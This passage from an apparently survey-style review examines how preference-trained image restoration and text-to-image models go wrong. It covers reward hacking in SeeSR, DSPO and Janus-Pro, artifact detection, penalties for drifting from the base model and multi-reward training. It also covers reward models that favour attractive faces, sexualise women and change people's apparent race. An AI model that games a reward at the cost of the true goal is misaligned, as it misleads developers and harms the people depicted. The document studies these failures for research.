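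This is the largest measured reduction in hallucination among the restoration methods in this section, and it came from a better comparison with the original image. SeeSR's earlier hallucinations were therefore at least partly due to a training loss that gave too little weight to what the picture showed. Human feedback might reduce hallucination too, but none of the preference-based methods was tested for this in a comparable way. The measurement also relies on GPT-4o's judgments. The 11 people whose ratings supported GPT-4o's reliability had judged the untuned models, so whether they would see the same improvement is untested.

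## How preference-trained models go wrong

A model trained on preferences learns from a score that only approximates what people choose, so its images can score higher while people like them less. Even if the model learns people's choices accurately, its images can harm someone who had no part in those choices.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Reward hacking means raising the score of an imperfect reward while the quality it stands for falls. Let $R$ be the reward used in training and $U$ the true goal, such as what people would choose after a careful look. If $p_0$ is the model before tuning and $p_\theta$ the model afterwards, reward hacking has occurred when

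$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[R]>\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[R]\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[U]<\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[U]$$

This can happen even if the reward closely matches people's ratings on ordinary pictures, because training searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose one restoration deserves 8 points out of 10 and gets 8, while another deserves 5 but gets 9 because the reward scores its gritty texture as detail. A few such errors in a test on thousands of pictures hardly affect the correlation with people's ratings, but a model trained on this reward learns to add grit everywhere.

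Cai and colleagues varied the automatic scores that replaced annotators in the second version of DSPO. These are the results on DRealSR:

| Scores used as the reward | PSNR | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 27.92 dB | 0.297 | 64.65 |
| Four that judge the output alone | 25.36 dB | 0.353 | 68.64 |
| Four that compare it with the original | 28.57 dB | 0.286 | 62.76 |
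| All eight | 27.97 dB | 0.287 | 65.82 |

On DRealSR, using only the no-reference scores raised MUSIQ by 4 points but lowered PSNR by 2.6 dB, or about 80% more squared error. On RealSR, PSNR fell by the same amount and MUSIQ rose by only 1.1 points. Combining all eight scores avoided the loss of fidelity but gave up most of the MUSIQ gain on DRealSR.

This is clearly reward hacking if the goal is an accurate record of the scene. If the goal is a picture people like, we can't tell from the experiment, because it reports only automatic scores and people often prefer outputs with a lower PSNR. In one example, the no-reference scores led to very realistic stamens in a flower, while the comparison scores led to a flower closer to the original.

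An experiment in *Hallucination Score* gives a clearer case. The researchers tuned SeeSR with a reward that combined squared error with MUSIQ, and varied the weight on MUSIQ. The last row of the table uses DINO features, which respond to what a picture shows, in place of squared error:

| Reward | PSNR | MUSIQ | Hallucination score (5 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 23.7 dB | 68.7 | 2.99 |
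| Squared error | 25.9 dB | 44.0 | 3.65 |
| Squared error and MUSIQ, weight 0.001 | 26.1 dB | 51.0 | 3.38 |
| Squared error and MUSIQ, weight 0.005 | 25.6 dB | 75.0 | 1.61 |
| DINO features and MUSIQ, weight 0.1 | 22.8 dB | 73.4 | 3.61 |

With a weight of 0.005, the tuned model beat the original on both measures it was trained on, by 2 dB in PSNR and 6 points in MUSIQ, but its hallucination score fell from 2.99 to 1.61. A developer who looked only at PSNR and MUSIQ would have concluded that its images had become more faithful and more attractive.

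Compared with training on squared error alone, this mixture raised MUSIQ by 31 points while increasing squared error by only about 7%. The model had probably learned to add a kind of false detail that raises MUSIQ but barely changes pixel values. Neither MUSIQ nor squared error measures what the picture shows, so combining them doesn't either. The DINO reward reached a similar MUSIQ with far less hallucination, though again only GPT-4o judged these versions.

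### Distorted objects in generated pictures

Reward hacking also affects models that generate pictures from text. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, an open text-to-image model, with four different rewards:

- HPS, a network trained to predict people's choices between pictures
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the things named in the prompt
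- ORM, an AI model tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Training on a single reward mainly improved scores of the same kind. Training on HPS raised aesthetic scores but made pictures match their prompts less closely, and training on Grounding DINO or ORM lowered aesthetic and preference scores. The model trained on HPS became unstable, and its scores started to collapse soon after 1,200 training steps.

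Using HPS as the reward led to garish, over-saturated colours, while Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes built around one object. All four settings also produced warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and merged bodies, such as a person with a bear's head. An object detector can recognise a tennis racket even if its frame is bent, so the distortion does not lower the reward.

To test this directly, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures. People had labelled one picture in each pair as free of artifacts and the other as containing them. A reward got one point for scoring the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie:

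| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 |
| DeQA-Score | 0.51 |
| HPS | 0.53 |
| ORM | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward (proposed by Hong and colleagues) | 0.80 |

HPS did barely better than the 0.50 expected from random guessing, although it was trained on human choices. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA gave the flawed picture a higher score than the clean one more often than the reverse. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both pictures the same score in about 70% of pairs, so they mostly failed to detect the artifacts.

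ArtifactReward asks an existing AI model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. Its score is the probability of "no" as a share of "yes" and "no" together:

$$R_{\text{artifact}}=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

The researchers used software to rewrite the question repeatedly, without retraining the model. Each rewrite responded to pictures the model had misjudged, and the whole process used about 200 labelled pictures. If those pictures overlap with the 202 test pairs, the accuracy of 0.80 is inflated.

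They then trained Janus-Pro with ArtifactReward added to the other rewards. The table shows results for the larger version of the model on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o scores the pictures:

| Training reward | Match to the prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
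| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS, Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Training on HPS made the pictures more attractive but less realistic. Adding ArtifactReward made them more realistic than they were before any tuning, but removed most of the gain in aesthetic quality. Hong and colleagues attribute that loss to less exaggerated colour.

A flawed reward can still be better than none. In the smaller version of Janus-Pro, training on HPS alone raised all three scores, with realism rising from 0.355 to 0.452. The benchmark's scores also come from an AI model, and nobody checked whether people preferred the pictures made with ArtifactReward.

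ArtifactReward needed few labels because they covered a specific fault in the images that current models produce. As a model changes, it may produce faults that no earlier label covers. This is a reason to keep collecting human labels on new outputs, as Xu, Chu and colleagues did in one variant of their restoration method.

### Penalties for leaving the original model

Many training methods, including DPO, penalise the tuned model for moving away from the original. A reward of $r$ then multiplies a picture's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

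Suppose the original model produces a defect once in a million pictures, and the reward for defective pictures is 10 points too high. With a penalty of $\beta=1$, the defect becomes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to a normal picture, so it appears in about 2% of outputs. Halving the penalty to $\beta=0.5$ raises the factor to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and almost every output has the defect.

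The penalty applies equally to defects and improvements. A rare but much better picture with the same reward advantage as a defective one would become more common by exactly the same factor. The penalty also offers little protection against faults that are already common in the original model, because the tuned model doesn't have to change much to produce more of them.

### Combining several rewards

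Another remedy is to train on several rewards at once, in the hope that an image that exploits a flaw in one reward will score lower on another. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why this works only partly.

One reason is that the highest possible score varies between prompts. For example, a picture of a plain white wall may never score as highly as a picture of a castle at sunset. If training pushes both towards the same target score, the model can only bring the wall closer to it by adding dramatic light or ornament that the prompt didn't ask for. Changing the weights of the rewards does not remove this pressure.

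The other reason is that some rewards predict people's choices poorly. On two sets of human preferences, CLIP predicted 60% of choices correctly and HPS 73%, while two newer rewards, ICT and HP, each predicted 88%. The researchers argue that such poor predictors are easier to exploit.

ICT and HP predicted people's past choices with similarly high accuracy, but their scores can still move in opposite directions during training. When Ba and colleagues trained a model on CLIP alone for 400 steps, its CLIP score rose by 7.3% and its ICT score by 6.2%, but HPS fell by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%.

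Ba and colleagues therefore set a separate target for each prompt. The model makes many pictures for the prompt, and software drops any picture if another scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. Training then moves the weaker pictures' scores towards those of the pictures that were kept. GPT-4o also checks for early signs of collapse. If it finds them, the system drops the weak reward responsible and returns to an earlier copy of the model.

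People preferred the resulting pictures in nearly 80% of comparisons, but only 17% of the pictures improved on all four rewards at once. When the researchers counted only two rewards, 48% improved on both. Even a method designed to satisfy several rewards together usually has to sacrifice one of them.

### Attractive faces

The remedies so far try to bring the reward closer to what people choose, which can't help if the choices themselves are the problem. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) showed 47 people sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, though two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by image quality and others by aesthetic preference, and everyone then rated how attractive each face was.

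To avoid confusing attractiveness with the quality of the AI's work, the researchers compared only the two real photographs in each set. Whichever instruction they had, participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. The effect was stronger when the instruction mentioned aesthetic preference ($p=0.028$), so asking about quality reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Part of the effect may come from the rankings influencing the attractiveness ratings, because participants gave the ratings afterwards and may have wanted to be consistent. Better lighting could also make a photograph look both sharper and more flattering.

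Reward models trained on such choices show a similar pattern. The researchers edited 40 attributes, such as hair colour, age and attractiveness, one at a time in 100 faces and measured how each reward changed. The correlation between attractiveness and reward was 0.68 for one version of HPS, 0.64 for PickScore and 0.30 for ImageReward. ImageReward's instructions to annotators put the least weight on personal taste, which may explain its lower correlation.

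The bias was strong enough to override a prompt. The researchers prompted PixArt-α, a text-to-image model, with "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPS score. A separate network rated the faces' attractiveness from 0 to 1. The average rating rose from 0.15 to 0.87 as the HPS score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. HPS receives the prompt along with the picture and should penalise a mismatch, so a higher score for a worse match is reward hacking. Giving a reward model access to the input does not ensure that the input affects the score enough.

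Fine-tuning on preference rewards had the same effect, and it lasted. As training went on, the faces produced by two image models became more attractive, younger and more often female. A casting director who wants an ordinary-looking middle-aged man could find such a model harder to use, even though its pictures score better.

Mannering and colleagues propose correcting the score directly:

$$\hat S=S+\beta_0A+\beta_1$$

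Here $S$ is the original score, $A$ is the predicted attractiveness of the face, and software chooses $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ so that the corrected score $\hat S$ contains as little information as possible about $A$ while staying close to $S$. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction lowered the correlation between attractiveness and the newest version of HPS from 0.33 to 0.09. It works only for a bias that someone has already identified and can measure. Training a model on the corrected scores would be a stronger test, because the model might find other features that correlate with attractiveness.

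### Sexualised pictures of women

A preference reward can also make ordinary pictures sexual. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bias at the End of the Score* with three text-to-image models that generate a picture in one step. Their prompts asked for full-length photographs of people doing everyday things, such as eating a pizza or holding a book, and specified the person's gender and sometimes race.

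The experiment did not retrain the models. It used a method called ReNO, which changes only the random noise $\varepsilon$ that a picture starts from:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\varepsilon_t+\eta\,\nabla_{\varepsilon_t}\big[K(\varepsilon_t)+\lambda R(G(\varepsilon_t,c),c)\big]$$

The model makes the picture $G(\varepsilon_t,c)$ from this noise and the prompt $c$, and $R$ is the reward. The term $K$ keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise, $\lambda$ is the weight of the reward, and $\eta$ is the step size. After 100 steps, the researchers compared the final picture with the first one.

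The researchers used a classifier to sort pictures into four levels of explicitness and counted everything above the lowest level as unsafe. None of their prompts were for explicit images. Optimising for PickScore raised the unsafe rate by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male subjects. The share of visible skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. PickScore had the largest effect of the rewards tested, and in some examples the optimisation removed the subject's clothes.

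PickScore's training data may explain this. The data comes from Pick-a-Pic, a web application where anonymous users type prompts and choose the picture they like better. If enough users wanted sexual pictures of women, a network trained to predict their choices would give such pictures higher scores. Nobody has tested this explanation by retraining PickScore without those choices. An earlier audit also found child sexual abuse material in the Pick-a-Pic dataset.

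The result shows that keeping a model close to its original state isn't enough to prevent unsafe pictures. The parameters never changed, and $K$ discouraged unusual noise, but the optimisation still found unsafe pictures among those the model could already make. Because noise optimisation searches separately for a high score on each picture, the result doesn't show how often a model fine-tuned on PickScore would sexualise women.

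### Changes of race

Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested whether optimising for a reward would change a person's apparent race when the prompt did not specify it. One-step models rarely depict some groups unless the prompt specifies them, so the researchers first searched for starting noise that would produce, for example, a Black female doctor from the prompt "photo of a doctor". They then optimised this noise for a reward and classified the person again.

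After optimisation with either HPS or ImageReward, the classifier labelled more than 80% of the Black subjects as White. Across all non-White groups, 89% of subjects changed to White with HPS, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP, while subjects who started as White almost always stayed White. ImageReward also changed the apparent gender of 39% of the women.

To build the classifier, the researchers averaged CLIP's features for photographs of real people, grouped by self-reported race and gender. The classifier assigned each generated person to the group with the closest average. Its labels depend on how CLIP, which has its own biases, represents a person's appearance, so lighting, hairstyle or clothing could affect them.

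The carefully chosen starting noise might also explain the results. If the model draws White doctors by default, almost any change to that noise might bring the default back. To check the direction of the effect, the researchers also optimised for a lower reward. Non-White subjects then mostly kept their apparent race, and with HPS and ImageReward some others came to look Black. The default alone is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

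The reward models also scored existing pictures unequally when the researchers compared sets of similar pictures in which mainly the person's race or gender varied. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest on average and Asian people lowest, even when the accompanying text was negative, such as "dishonest". The reward models tended to score women higher in jobs where most American workers are women, and men higher in jobs where most are men.

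Careful data collection did not prevent these biases. HPS had used a language model to remove bias from its dataset's prompts, and ImageReward's annotators had rated harmlessness. ImageReward's instructions may have made it less sensitive to attractiveness, but they did not stop it from changing people's race.

### From preference data to video

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced social bias from human choices to video models. They selected pairs of pictures, one of a man and one of a woman doing the same activity, and checked which picture annotators had preferred. In HPDv2, the dataset behind HPS, annotators mostly preferred the man for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they mostly preferred the woman for 11 of 18 activities.

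The Pick-a-Pic result is weak, because annotators with no gender preference would favour women in at least 11 of 18 activities about a quarter of the time by chance. The contrast between the datasets still matters, because a developer who switches rewards may also change which gender the reward favours.

The researchers then compared two video models with versions that other teams had tuned on preference rewards. On prompts that named an ethnic group but no gender, tuning raised the average share of men from about 74% to 76% in one pair and from 88% to 92% in the other. The second pair's tuning also used two rewards that compare video with text, so HPS may not have caused that whole increase.

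For prompts that mentioned only "a person", the evidence that ethnicity changed is weaker. The study reports an index of how far each group's share departs from an equal split. In the second pair, this index fell for White people, which Cai, Qiu and colleagues interpret as a reduction in White dominance. But the published values are consistent only if the equal split was one fifth before tuning and one quarter afterwards, because Black people had disappeared from the videos. On that reading, White people appeared in about 374 of 420 videos before tuning and 373 afterwards. In the first pair, the number rose from about 407 to 413. Most of the imbalance therefore existed before tuning with preference rewards, which did not correct it.

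### Whose preferences count

Preference data usually comes from the people who are easiest to recruit. Pick-a-Pic relied on anonymous users of a website, ImageReward on a data-labelling company, and DSPO on ten image-processing specialists. Their choices stand in for the preferences of everyone who will use the model or appear in its pictures.

Adding more raters would make the average more reliable but not fairer. Suppose 90 of 100 raters slightly prefer one version of a portrait, and the other 10 find it demeaning. A pairwise vote records a clear win for that version because it measures how many people prefer a picture, not how strongly anyone objects. Training on that vote makes similar portraits more common for everybody.

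Developers could report results separately for different groups of raters, or let some objections rule out an image instead of averaging them with matters of taste. Ruling out images would suit sexualised pictures, which mainly harm the person shown, because a viewer's enjoyment doesn't justify that harm. It would work less well for race because, as with the male engineers, no single portrait is objectionable.

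A generated image of a doctor depicts no real person, so the closest substitute for asking the subject is to ask people from the group the image represents. Restoration starts from a photo of a real person who could recognise a wrong face, but the preference methods described here learn from strangers' ratings or automatic scores. A phone app could let its owner check whether a restored family portrait looks right, but nobody can ask an unidentified man in security footage.
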